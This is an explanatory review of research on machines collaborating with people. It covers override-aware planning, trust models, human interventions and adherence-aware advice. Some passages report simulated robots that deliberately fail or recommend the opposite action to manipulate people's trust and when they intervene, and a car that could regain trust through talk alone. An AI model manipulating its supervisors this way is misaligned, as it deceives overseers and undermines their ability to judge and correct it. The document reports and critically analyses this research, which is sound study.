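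The machine then chooses its proposals by Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates how good an action is by simulating many possible futures. Çelikok and colleagues adapt a version of it that Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018), in *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, developed for problems where the model is unknown. It works like this:

1. Draw one candidate person at random, with more probable candidates more likely to come up.
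2. Simulate a future with that person. At each step, choose a proposal, favouring those that have done well so far or that the search has rarely tried, and look up whether this candidate would override it.
3. Add up the rewards and use the total to update the average score of each proposal made along the way.
4. After many simulations, make the first proposal with the highest average score.
5. Observe how the real person responds, remove the candidates who would have responded differently, and search again.

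The first step saves a lot of work because the machine doesn't have to average over all the candidates at every simulated step. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) explains why. A simulation only reaches the branch where the passenger has overridden the short road if it drew a candidate who would do that, so the candidates in that branch are already the right ones for deciding what to do next. The running time of this kind of search also doesn't depend on the number of states, as *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning in Factored POMDPs* (2018) points out.

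The approach still requires a manageable set of candidates. Çelikok and colleagues suggest training a neural network to predict the overrides of new candidates that turn up partway through a task, but their experiments didn't need one. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), the assistant plans under far more uncertainty about what a person wants. The person could have any of about $10^{400}$ goals, compared with around ten in most earlier studies of this kind. But that assistant acts on the task directly, and the person can't approve or reject each action.

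### The doughnut-shop experiment

The centaur experiments used only simulated people, and a program generated all their overrides by applying the rule above. The results show that the machine can learn about people who follow the rule, but not that real people follow it.

The first experiment is the car ride past the doughnut shop. The car discounts exponentially, multiplying rewards by 0.95 for each step of delay, and the passenger discounts hyperbolically. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that exponential discounting is the only kind that never leads people to change their minds just because time has passed. The example comes from *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), which distinguishes two kinds of hyperbolic discounter. A naive one doesn't expect to give in near the shop,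 while a sophisticated one does and can choose a route that avoids the temptation. Çelikok and colleagues' passenger is naive, which is why the car can help.

The car knows neither the passenger's discount rate nor their override cost. It starts with 2,000 candidates, made by combining 400 discount rates with five override costs. To work out what so many hyperbolic passengers would do, it uses the fact that a hyperbolic discount is a weighted average of exponential ones:

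$$\frac{1}{1+\gamma t}=\int_0^1 \frac{1}{\gamma}\,\lambda^{\frac{1}{\gamma}-1}\,\lambda^t\,d\lambda$$

The car can therefore solve the task for each of a range of exponential rates $\lambda$ and average the results for each passenger. The average is exact for any fixed route. But the best route may change with $\lambda$, and averaging the values of these different routes can make the passenger's options look better than any single route would be.

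With a strongly hyperbolic passenger ($\gamma$ of 2 or more), the three outcomes described earlier occurred at these override costs:

| Override cost | What the pair ends up doing |
|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | Takes the short road until the passenger stops for a doughnut |
| 0.21 to 0.4 | Takes the detour to the vegan restaurant |
| Above 0.4 | Takes the short road to the vegan restaurant |

In the middle range, the car first tried the short road, and the passenger took the wheel. The car then updated its belief and took the detour in later episodes, which greatly increased the pair's total reward. When $\gamma$ was 0.5 or less, the passenger discounted almost exponentially, agreed with the car, and never overrode it.

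Even an override cost of 0.2 is a serious obstacle, because the passenger discounts steeply. With $\gamma=7.5$, the value used in the main runs, a meal that gives a reward of −10 on arrival and +20 a step later is worth only about 0.18 to the passenger from five steps away. The range in which the detour works is narrow and probably depends on the layout of this map.

### When the person is right and the machine is wrong

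The second experiment uses the food-and-shelter grid from the 2017 simulations. Moves fail 10% of the time, but the simulated person thinks that straight moves fail 55% of the time and diagonal moves always fail. In the earlier work the machine was given these beliefs, but here it has to infer them, starting with 1,200 combinations of error size and override cost.

The machine needed about ten of the 100 steps to identify the person's model. From then on it could predict which diagonal moves the person would tolerate, and the pair consistently earned more than either the person acting alone or a naive machine that ignored the person. The penalty for overriding was only 0.05, so the person could still block most of what they disliked.

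Çelikok and colleagues then swapped the two models, so that the person had the correct odds and the machine wrongly treated diagonal moves as unreliable. A naive machine did very badly, because the person kept overriding it and each override reduced its reward by 0.2. The machine that learned about the person soon earned about as much reward as the person would have alone. Çelikok and colleagues conclude that a person can teach the machine a better policy by overriding it.

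As in a multi-view decision process, though, the machine never learns that its own model is wrong. It defers because this person overrides readily, and it might return to its old policy with someone more reluctant to override.

In a third run, both models were correct, but the naive machine still did slightly worse than the others. Its tree search sometimes chose a bad move because it ran for a limited time. A machine that paid attention to the person's overrides could use them to compensate.

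These conditions are favourable for learning because the machine's candidates included close matches to the truth and the person always followed the override rule. With a real person, one unexplained override could eliminate every candidate that otherwise matched well, unless the machine allowed for mistakes.

### Convincing the person first

In both experiments, the person and the machine could see exactly where they were and disagreed only about what to do. If they can't see everything, they may also disagree about the current state, even when they have made the same observations. Çelikok and colleagues call this the belief alignment problem and illustrate it with a rover that collects rocks.

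The rover gets a reward for each good rock it picks up and a penalty for each bad one. It knows where the rocks are but not which are good. Its sensor can measure a rock from anywhere, but the readings get less reliable with distance and are perfect only from on top of the rock. The machine correctly believes that the sensor works well at long range, so it plans to measure all the rocks from the starting corner and drive only to the good ones. The person thinks the sensor is terrible and wants to drive to every rock and measure it there.

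Driving part of the way and measuring from there, much as the car took a detour, may not work as a compromise. Suppose both start out 50% sure that a particular rock is good, and the machine thinks a distant reading is right 95% of the time, while the person thinks it's right 55% of the time. After a reading of "good", the machine is 95% sure the rock is good and the person is 55% sure. The machine proposes picking up the rock, and the person, who still thinks it's close to a coin toss, says no.

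The machine could keep measuring until the person is convinced. If the person wants to be 90% sure, this takes at least 11 readings, all of which have to come out "good". For a rock eight steps away, it would be quicker to drive over and measure it from on top, as the person wanted in the first place. So the machine has a better plan and may be able to persuade the person to accept it, but persuading them would take more time than the plan saves.

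Çelikok and colleagues prove a theorem about when the two beliefs will get closer. It assumes that the machine is right about the sensor and that the two agree about how actions change the world. The theorem limits how far apart their beliefs can be, on average, after one more action and observation. (It measures this by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the beliefs are identical.) The limit depends on three things:

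- **How much the world mixes.** If an action tends to lead to the same place wherever you start, old disagreements about the starting point stop mattering, and the beliefs get closer.
- **How informative the observations are.** Good observations pull the beliefs together, especially when they are far apart.
- **How wrong the person is about the sensor.** The more wrong they are, the more the two can disagree about what an observation means, which can push their beliefs apart.

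The rover gets no help from mixing, because driving around doesn't change which rocks are good. Only measuring can bring the beliefs together, and it takes time. Measuring can also push them apart at first. In the example, the two agreed completely before the first reading and disagreed by 40 percentage points after it.

The theorem gives a guarantee only for fairly small errors about the sensor. With one rock and a sensor that is right 95% of the time, the limit can fall below the current distance only if the person thinks the sensor is at least about 89% accurate, and even then only if the beliefs are almost as far apart as possible. Someone who thinks it is 55% accurate is well outside that range, although enough readings would still convince them.

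Çelikok and colleagues analysed the rover on paper, without running an experiment. They suggest that a machine with more ways to communicate could explain its predictions to the person, who might also learn that the sensor is better than they thought. Either might be much more efficient than taking 11 readings.

### Inferring a bad memory

People can also have wrong beliefs because they have forgotten something. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) tested whether a machine can work out how forgetful someone is by watching what they do. The machine doesn't propose anything in this part of the study, so there are no overrides to learn from.

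The simulated person has to get through a T-shaped maze. A room at the bottom contains an object, such as a ball, and the person earns a reward for going to whichever end of the T has the same object. They earn more if they get there quickly. At each step, each of their memories of the object disappears with probability $\theta$. The person plans as well as possible given what they remember and how forgetful they are.

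This produced some recognisably human behaviour. With a perfect memory, the person looked at the object once and went straight to the right end. At $\theta=0.4$, they looked several times before leaving. At 0.7, they set off, seemed to forget what they had seen, and went back to check. At 1, they guessed without looking. An observer who assumed a perfect memory might have thought the person who went back was confused about the goal.

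For each of several possible values of $\theta$, the machine simulates many versions of what the person might remember at that moment. Whenever the person acts, it gives more weight to the versions that would have made that action likely. The average error in its estimate of $\theta$ fell by 90% within 45 steps and by 95% within 78. Some values were hard to tell apart. In one run with a true value of 0.4, the machine took a while to rule out 0.6.

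Zhu and colleagues then let the machine help by reminding the person of what they had seen or telling them which way to go. Giving directions carried a larger penalty for the machine. It learned to leave people alone if their memory was good ($\theta$ of 0.3 or less) and to give reminders and directions to people who were moderately forgetful. When $\theta$ was 0.9 or more, it relied more on directions, since the person would probably forget a reminder straight away.

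The test was easy in some respects. The machine was given the layout of the maze and the exact rule for forgetting, and the true value of $\theta$ was always one of its 11 candidates. The simulated people believed every reminder. The study shows that a machine can recover a memory limit from behaviour when it has the right theory of memory, but the authors acknowledge that their theory is probably too simple for real people.

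### Proposals that are hard to check

In the centaur model, effort works in the machine's favour. If the person does nothing, the proposal goes ahead. But when an assistant suggests a change to a document or a program, nothing usually happens until the person accepts it, and first they have to check it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *Propose to Learn, Learn to Propose*, study this case. They model the probability that a person accepts a proposal as

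$$P(\text{accept})=\sigma\big(\kappa\,[\Delta V-\rho\,g(d)]\big)$$

Here $\Delta V$ is how much better the person would find the result, $d$ is the size of the change, $g(d)$ is how the burden of checking grows with that size, and $\rho$ is how hard this person finds checking. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the gain and the burden into a probability, and $\kappa$ determines how sharply the person responds to that difference. A person is more likely than not to accept when the gain exceeds the burden.

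Suppose a change of size $d$ is worth $d$ to the person, checking it is a burden of $0.5d^2$, and $\kappa$ is 1. They accept a change of size 1 about 62% of the time, one of size 2 half the time, and one of size 3 only 18% of the time.

An assistant that wants to know how hard this person finds checking can learn more by proposing a change of size 3 than one of size 2, which the person is equally likely to accept or reject. The Fisher information, a standard measure of information, is about three times as high at size 3. Differences in $\rho$ matter more for larger changes, so the response reveals more about $\rho$, up to the point where everyone says no. Zhu and colleagues prove that, in their model, the most informative size is always one that the person will probably reject, provided that the burden eventually outgrows the gain.

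The test of this idea used an assistant that plans two proposals ahead and takes into account what it would learn from the first response. In one task, the simulated person secretly preferred one of four branches of a network and found large jumps hard to check. The assistant got them to their goal 51.5% of the time, compared with 21.5% for the best planner that looked only one step ahead and 99% for a planner that knew everything about the person. When checking was easier, planning the extra step had no advantage.

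In a second task, the assistant could make an immediately attractive proposal or use its first proposal to find out what the person wanted. It always chose to find out, and it succeeded 81.5% of the time. A planner that looked equally far ahead, but did not account for what it would learn from the first response, never chose to find out and succeeded 55.5% of the time. So the benefit came from planning to learn, not from looking ahead alone.

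### How real people decide to step in

There is some evidence from real people that a version of the override rule can predict interventions. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, studied people supervising a robot arm, which moves too continuously to ask permission for each action. The person has to decide whether to step in before seeing what the robot will do. In their model, the probability of an intervention is

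$$\Phi\big(Q(s,a)-\mathbb{E}[Q(s,a')]-c\big)$$

where $a$ is what the person would do, $a'$ is what they expect the robot to do, and $c$ is the effort of intervening. The function $\Phi$ (the cumulative normal distribution) makes the rule a matter of degree. If the expected gain equals the effort, the person intervenes half the time. A single surprising intervention therefore doesn't rule anything out completely.

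Ten people supervised a real robot arm as it tried to fit an octagonal block through a hole. They intervened about 30–40% of the time, and the model predicted when they would intervene better than a plain neural network trained on earlier interventions or a baseline that always predicted no intervention. The model also learns from the moments when people leave the robot alone, which many earlier methods did not use. However, its predictions use only the current situation, while people may wait to see whether the robot recovers from a mistake.

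Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, found that people do look further back. They recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot on three tasks, 24 runs in total. For each moment, they compared the value of the robot's action with that of the best available action. The result was almost the same whether or not the person had intervened. Progress over the preceding steps did differ, and people stepped in when the robot had stopped getting closer to its goal or had started to slip back.

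The researchers then built simulated people who intervene when progress stalls and used them to rank six learning algorithms. The ranking exactly matched the one obtained with real people. Simulated people who reacted to individual bad actions, as earlier work had assumed people do, gave a less accurate ranking.

This doesn't refute the override rule, because the rule is about the person's own estimates. Teegavarapu and colleagues calculated the values from a policy they had trained, and a participant might have thought an action was terrible when it was fine. Their participants also couldn't see and veto individual proposals. But if people with a veto behave the same way, a machine that attributes each override to its latest proposal will often learn the wrong thing. For example, a passenger who takes the wheel after twenty minutes in traffic may have no objection to the left turn the car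 has just proposed.

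## Acting on a person's trust to change how often they intervene

People who step in because a robot has been struggling for a while are reacting to its history as well as to what it is doing now. There are too many possible histories for a planner to prepare for each one, so *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) summarises the history in a single hidden number, the person's trust in the robot. Trust rises when the robot succeeds and falls when it fails, and people who trust the robot more intervene less.

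A robot that tracks trust can change a person's beliefs by choosing which actions they see it take first. Çelikok and colleagues' car instead learns what its passenger believes and picks proposals to suit those beliefs, which stay the same throughout.

### Clearing a table

In the task that Chen and colleagues studied, a robot arm and a person clear three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. The robot reaches for one object at a time. The person sees which one it is going for, and either lets the robot continue or picks up the object themselves. The pair earns these rewards:

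| | Bottle | Can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dropping a sealed bottle does no harm, but a dropped can spills and a dropped glass breaks. The robot gets no reward when the person intervenes, even though the object is still cleared from the table, because the robot is supposed to save the person effort.

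The model is called a trust-POMDP. The robot can see the table but not the person's trust $\theta$, which runs from 1 to 7, so it keeps a belief about it. The first equation describes how trust changes:

$$\theta_{t+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(\alpha_e\,\theta_t+\beta_e,\;\sigma_e)$$

Here $e$ is the event that just happened, such as the robot moving a bottle or the person taking the glass. Each kind of event has its own $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\sigma$. New trust is a linear function of old trust, plus random variation of size $\sigma_e$. For example, if $\alpha$ is 0.8 and $\beta$ is 1.4 for a success, trust rises on average from 3 to 3.8, but only from 6 to 6.2.

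The second equation gives the probability $P$ that the person lets the robot continue with object $j$:

$$b=S(\gamma_j\,\theta+\eta_j),\qquad P=S\big(b\,r_j^{\text{success}}+(1-b)\,r_j^{\text{fail}}\big)$$

The function $S(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability. Trust determines $b$, the chance of success that the person gives the robot, through two constants for each object, $\gamma_j$ and $\eta_j$. The person then weighs the two rewards by that chance. Putting the rewards from the table into the equation gives these chances of an intervention:

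| Chance of success, according to the person | Bottle | Can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38% | 73% | 95% |
| 90% | 29% | 20% | 14% |

Gaining the person's confidence greatly reduces how often they intervene when the robot reaches for the glass, but has very little effect with the bottles. The equation is a bit crude. It predicts that someone certain the robot will succeed with a bottle still intervenes 27% of the time, and it has no setting for how sharply people respond to the rewards.

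### How well the model fits

Chen and colleagues recruited 231 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk to provide data for the model, and 222 gave usable responses. Participants watched a video of the robot reaching for an object, chose whether to intervene, and saw a second video of the outcome. After each object they answered four questions about their trust in the robot. In one round of data collection the robot always succeeded, and in the other it failed with high probability.

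Trust rose when the robot succeeded and dropped when it failed, and the drop was largest among people who had trusted the robot most. After a person intervened, trust stayed level or dipped slightly.

The researchers then checked whether trust helped to predict interventions by comparing the model with a trust-free version, in which the person's estimate $b$ for each object never changes. The log-likelihood, which is higher when a model makes people's actual choices more probable, was −153.37 with trust and −156.40 without it, so the observed choices were about 21 times as probable under the trust model.

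This is weak evidence, because the trust model has at least three more adjustable constants to fit the data with. Akaike's information criterion, a common correction for extra constants, would remove nearly all of its advantage. Chen and colleagues had also reported the same two figures before the second round of data collection, so the figures probably cover only the 76 usable participants from the first round. A better test of the model is whether planning with it improves a robot's performance.

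### Why the bottles go first

Chen and colleagues compared two robots. One planned with the trust-POMDP, and the other, which they call myopic, planned with the trust-free model. Neither had access to the survey answers, so the trust-POMDP robot had to estimate trust from what had happened so far. It moved the three bottles first, then the can, and the glass last. The myopic robot used the opposite order. Both robots always succeeded.

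| | Online, with videos | In person, with a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants with the trust-POMDP robot | 101 | 10 |
| Participants with the myopic robot | 100 | 10 |
| Fall in interventions on the can | 54% | 100% |
| Fall in interventions on the glass | 31% | 71% |

Pairs with the trust-POMDP robot earned significantly more reward in both experiments (p = 0.006 online and 0.004 in person). The test statistics imply a gain of about 0.4 standard deviations online and 1.5 in person, but the in-person figure could be far off because each group had only ten people.

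Either robot would earn 8 if nobody intervened, but the order changes how much people have seen of the robot by the time it reaches for the glass. Suppose 60% of people would take the glass themselves at the start, but only 20% would after watching the robot move everything else. The robot then earns an average of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 from the glass if it moves it first, and 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 if it moves it last. People who stop the robot learn nothing about what it can do, so it helps to start with bottles, where even someone who doesn't trust the robot has little reason to intervene.

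The myopic robot was easy to beat, though. In a model without trust, people intervene equally often whatever the order, so the order matters only because the robot slightly discounts later rewards. With the study's discount factor of 0.99, taking the most valuable objects first gains about 0.1 points out of 8. For that small gain, the myopic robot started with the object that people were most likely to take from it. A robot that picked objects at random would probably have scored between the two robots, but the experiments didn't include one.

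Average trust was also similar in the two groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that early successes raise trust more than later ones, so participants who let the myopic robot move the glass at the start gained a lot of trust at once, which offset the lower trust of those who had intervened. If so, the trust-POMDP robot did better because people already trusted it when it reached for the glass, not because they trusted it more overall.

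Something other than trust could have contributed. One group saw the glass last and the other saw it first, so anything that makes people less watchful over time would have the same effect. Anthropic's testers, for example, refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. But the participants here saw only five objects, and those who reported more trust intervened less on the glass, so trust probably explains at least part of the result.

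### Dropping bottles on purpose

More trust was always better in these experiments because the robot never failed. Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that drops the glass 90% of the time. Letting this robot try the glass earns 0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9 = −7.8 on average, so the person should step in. The robot's best plan was to reach for the glass first, before it had earned any trust.

The researchers then let the simulated robot fail on purpose with any object, and cut the reward for moving a bottle from 1 to 0.3. The best policy now started with the can, to test the person's trust. If the person took the can, their trust was probably low already, and the robot went on to the glass without failing on purpose. If the person let it move the can, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles and reached for the glass last, when the person had probably lost enough trust to intervene.

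Failing with all three bottles loses at most 0.9 points, so it is worthwhile if it makes the person at least 12 percentage points more likely to take the glass than moving the bottles properly would. If each bottle had its original value of 1, failing could lose 3 points and would have to make an intervention up to 38 percentage points more likely. The strategy therefore depends on having some failures that lose few points.

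Over 10,000 simulated runs, the reward-maximizing policy earned an average reward of −1.36, while a policy that tried to maximize trust earned −1.65. Chen and colleagues conclude that maximizing trust can hurt performance when the robot is likely to fail. That seems right, but the difference in reward is only about 6% of a standard deviation. The reward-maximizing policy was also bound to earn more, since the simulated people behaved exactly as the robot's model predicted.

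Neither score is good. The pair would have earned 0 if the person had cleared the whole table. They could have earned up to 2 + 3 × 0.3 = 2.9 if the robot had been able to ask the person to take the glass and had then moved everything else itself. Chen and colleagues had the robot fail on purpose because their robot arm couldn't speak. They didn't test this strategy on people, who might object to being misled. People might also notice that the robot was suddenly dropping bottles when it had just handled a can.

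*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) lists other ways to lower trust: moving a robot in ways that show what it can't do, letting people see situations where it tends to fail, and telling them outright that it is only partly reliable. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan (2025) reduced over-reliance on an AI assistant with forced pauses and, when users' trust was high, explanations of why its answer might be wrong.

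A robot that plans only for task reward can also exploit distrust. In the simulations of *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (2021), such a robot recommended the opposite of the action it was trying to get the person to take when the person's trust was low. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) removed this behaviour in simulation by adding a reward for gaining trust, while limiting how much task reward the robot could lose as a result.

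### Robots that fail and can ask for help

In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), participants supervised a simulated robot as it collected objects from grocery shelves. The robot could try to collect each object itself or ask the participant to collect it with a joystick, and the participant could interrupt the robot's attempts. The robot succeeded in 97% of attempts with easy objects and 75% with hard ones, which had obstacles in the way. A success scored 3 points, a failure −4, an interruption 0, and a request for help 1.

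The researchers used data from 33 people to fit a model with only two levels of trust. With hard objects, people let the robot try 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% when it was low. With easy objects, they almost always let it try. Trust changed as follows:

| What happened | Chance that low trust became high | Chance that high trust became low |
|---|---|---|
| Success with an easy object | 0% | 0% |
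| Success with a hard object | 64% | 0% |
| Failure or interruption, easy object | 0% | 71% |
| Failure or interruption, hard object | 12% | 33% |
| Request for help, hard object | 13% | 0% |

The figures for low trust are rough because participants rarely lost trust in the robot. The 13% figure for requests, for instance, has a standard error of 17 percentage points, so asking for help may not have restored trust at all.

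If the first row is right, starting with easy tasks won't help a robot that has already lost someone's trust. It has to succeed at something hard, but people often interrupt a robot they don't trust when it tries to handle a difficult object. Chen and colleagues did find that moving bottles raised trust, perhaps because their participants were still forming a first impression. A model with only two levels of trust could also miss small gains.

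Mangalindan and colleagues used their model to plan when the robot should ask for help. Under the best policy, the robot never asked for help with easy objects, and asked for help with hard ones unless the probability that the person's trust was high exceeded about 0.73. They tested this policy with 18 new people, each of whom also worked with a robot that ignored trust and never asked for help. The median score over 40 objects was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other. Participants reported more trust in the trust-aware robot afterwards.

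However, the robot's improvement probably came more from adapting to people's trust than from changing it. An uninterrupted attempt at a hard object earns 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 on average. Allowing for interruptions, an attempt is worth 0.94 × 1.25 ≈ 1.18 when trust is high and 0.43 × 1.25 ≈ 0.54 when it is low, while asking for help is worth 1. Attempting is therefore better when the probability of high trust is above 0.73, which is also the policy's threshold. A robot that accounted for trust but maximized only the reward from the current object would have acted almost identically.

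People may also interrupt for reasons that have little to do with the robot's record. Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), in *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, gave supervisors a second task to do at the same time and modelled their engagement and trust. Participants were more likely to interrupt the robot on hard objects when trust and engagement were both low. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) instead accounts for what the robot says after a failure, such as an apology, promise, explanation or denial.

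### How much trust to aim for

For Chen and colleagues, trust matters only because it affects the team's reward. Yu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications*, make trust itself a requirement. In their example, a self-driving car has to visit three places in order without the driver's trust falling below 2 out of 7. On arrival, there must be at least a 50% chance that trust is 6 or higher. The car influences trust by choosing its route, because each road may bring a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck, and the driver's trust depends on how the car handles them. The researchers tested the approach with 21 people in a driving simulator. These requirements stop the car from alarming its driver, but they don't stop it from earning more trust than it deserves. The same method could presumably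 set an upper limit on trust too.

Webb and Hunt (2026), in *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, propose aiming for trust that is good enough for the task. A search-and-rescue robot may need only modest trust to search a building, but much more when the situation involves a moral choice. If trust is too low, the robot can try to build it, or it can give the person more control so that the task requires less trust. If the robot isn't capable of the task, it should lower the person's trust. This fits the table-clearing results, where the robot that never failed needed to raise trust and the one that dropped the glass needed to lower it.

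A machine can also influence people in ways that reduce their trust in it. Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, studied a self-driving car that repeatedly merges in front of a human driver. The person is driving a different car, so the two don't form a centaur, but the self-driving car faces a similar problem. Drivers who learn that it will always give way stop letting it in. If it behaves unpredictably, they become more cautious and yield.

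In the study, 30 people in a driving simulator each did 20 merges with three versions of the car, then rated them out of 7:

| Version | Median trust | Median comfort |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | 5 | 5 |
| Switches between the two | 3 | 4 |
| Unpredictable | 2 | 2 |

The version that switched became unpredictable when too many of its recent merges had failed or when the driver seemed to expect it to give way. It got drivers to yield about as well as the unpredictable version did. They trusted it slightly more than that version but much less than the predictable one. The table-clearing robot got people to cooperate by earning their trust, whereas this car had to lose some of the drivers' trust to get them to yield.

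It may also be a mistake to treat trust as a single number. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, notes that someone might find a car's route suggestions useful and still not want it to handle a difficult manoeuvre. One number is enough if it predicts what people do in both cases, but a model fitted to one task may not carry over to another. This matters especially for deliberate failure, because dropping bottles protects the glass only if people who see it conclude that the robot is also bad with glasses. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that trust may have several dimensions, and that a robot's abilities may change over time, which their model doesn't allow for.

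Feng also warns that after a driving failure, a talking car could win back the driver's trust through good conversation alone. The driver would then be less likely to intervene, even though the car would be just as likely to fail again.

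## The case for giving advice the person is likely to follow

In decision support, the machine can only recommend. A doctor who disagrees with a suggested dose can prescribe a different one without having to override anything. People often ignore advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, cite a World Health Organization finding that long-term adherence to treatment for chronic illness can be as low as 50%. They argue that a machine should therefore choose its advice based on what will happen when the person follows only some of it. This advice may differ from what the machine would do if it were in charge.

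### Mixing advice with habit

The adherence-aware MDP of Grand-Clément and Pauphilet adds two things to an ordinary MDP. One is a baseline policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, which is what the person did before the machine came along. The other is the person's adherence level $\theta$. If the machine recommends the policy $\pi_{\text{alg}}$, the policy that the person carries out is

$$\pi_{\text{eff}}=\theta\,\pi_{\text{alg}}+(1-\theta)\,\pi_{\text{base}}$$

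At each step, the person follows the advice with probability $\theta$ and otherwise acts out of habit. The machine searches for the advice policy $\pi_{\text{alg}}$ that gives the person's resulting policy, $\pi_{\text{eff}}$, the highest expected reward.

For example, suppose that someone's habit is to stay put, which earns 4. Going on earns 10 if they also follow a second piece of advice, and 0 if they don't. A person who has gone on can expect $10\theta$, so going on is the better advice only if $\theta$ is more than 0.4. Advising it earns $\theta\times 10\theta+(1-\theta)\times 4$ on average:

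| Adherence level | Advised to go on | Advised to stay put |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 3.7 | 4 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 5.2 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 7.2 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 4 |

At an adherence level of 0.3, the person would have been better off without the machine's advice to continue. The advice does the most harm at 0.2. At lower levels the person rarely continues, and at higher levels they are more likely to finish what they started.

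To find the best advice in a larger task, the machine can solve a second MDP in which every action already includes the person's lapses. If $P$ and $r$ are the original transition probabilities and expected rewards, and $P_{\text{base}}$ and $r_{\text{base}}$ are those that result from the person's habit, the new ones are

$$P'(s'\mid s,a)=\theta\,P(s'\mid s,a)+(1-\theta)\,P_{\text{base}}(s'\mid s)$$

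$$r'(s,a)=\theta\,r(s,a)+(1-\theta)\,r_{\text{base}}(s)$$

In the example, this replaces "go on" with an action that goes on with probability $\theta$ and otherwise stays put. The new problem is an ordinary MDP, so standard methods solve it efficiently, and one fixed recommendation for each state is enough. The person's habit and adherence level stay the same whatever the machine recommends. A machine that has to commit to a policy in a multi-view decision process faces a much harder problem, because the person reacts to everything the machine plans to do.

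The best advice changes only at certain levels of adherence, such as 0.4 in the example. When adherence is close enough to 1, the machine can give the standard advice, which is the policy that would be best if the person always followed it. When adherence is close to 0, it can recommend the person's habit. A machine that adjusts its advice this way never leaves the person worse off than their habit would, and higher adherence never lowers the expected reward.

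### When a single lapse does lasting damage

Going on loses at most 0.4 points in the example. But Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that, for any adherence level between 0 and 1, there are tasks in which the standard advice does worse than the old practice by an arbitrarily large amount.

The task in the proof could describe a doctor with a new treatment. The usual treatment gets the patient to a state that earns 1 at every step from then on. The new one can lead to the same state and earns a bonus of 0.1 on the way. But the doctor isn't used to it, and the doctor's usual follow-up sends the patient to a state that loses 1 at every step forever.

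With a discount factor of 0.99, the old practice is worth about 98. Recommending the new treatment adds 0.1 if the doctor always follows the advice, but subtracts 1.8 if they follow it 99% of the time and 17.6 if they follow it 90% of the time. The new treatment is worth recommending only to a doctor who follows more than 99.95% of the advice. As the discount factor approaches 1, the damage from one lapse grows without limit, while the bonus stays about the same.

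The standard advice fails in both examples because it leads people into situations where their habits are bad. They had never been in those situations before, so their past results don't show the problem.

The losses were smaller in simulations of two more ordinary tasks. In one, a machine wears out over several stages and someone has to decide when to repair it. In the other, a doctor chooses a low, medium or high dose for a patient whose condition may worsen, and higher doses earn less reward because they are more invasive. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet compared the standard advice with the best advice for each adherence level:

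| Task | Person's habit | Standard advice is best at adherence of | Largest loss from standard advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs | Never repair | 0.88 or more | 13.3% |
| Dosing | Always low | 0.82 or more | 6.5% |
| Dosing | Always medium | 0.51 or more | 1.0% |
| Dosing | Always high | 0.20 or more | About 0% |

The standard dosing advice is to give low doses in the two mildest states and high doses in the other three. It relies on the doctor to raise the dose when the patient gets worse, which is presumably why it does badly with a doctor who tends to give low doses. A doctor who tends to give high doses may give some patients more than they need, but this makes the results only slightly worse.

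These are small, invented problems with deliberately extreme habits, so the percentages are a poor guide to real hospitals or factories. The problems still suggest that knowing the person's habit can matter as much as knowing their adherence level. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet advise checking how recommendations perform at different adherence levels before people start using them.

### Where one adherence level is too simple

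The model treats each decision on whether to follow the advice as an independent random event. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that the same advice is best against some much less friendly people, including one who always gives the advice a weight of at least $\theta$ but gives it more weight only when that does harm. Their proof doesn't cover people whose random decisions are linked over time.

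The best advice can change when a person's decisions are linked. Suppose that 30% of people follow everything the machine recommends and the rest follow nothing. Average adherence is 0.3, but advising people to go on earns 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8, because nobody goes on and then ignores the second piece of advice. Advising people to go on is better when those who follow the first piece of advice follow the second more than 40% of the time, which can't be determined from average adherence alone.

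People may also follow some recommendations more readily than others. If they were equally likely to follow every recommendation, the best advice in a one-step problem would still be the best action. But suppose a doctor usually prescribes a low dose, worth 5, when a medium dose is worth 8 and a high dose 10. If the doctor accepts a high dose 30% of the time and a medium dose 80% of the time, recommending the high dose is worth an average of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 5 = 6.5, and recommending the medium dose is worth 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 5 = 7.4. The machine does better by recommending the medium dose, even though the high dose would be better if the doctor accepted it. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet extend their model to cover this case, and the machine can still find the best advice by solving an ordinary MDP.

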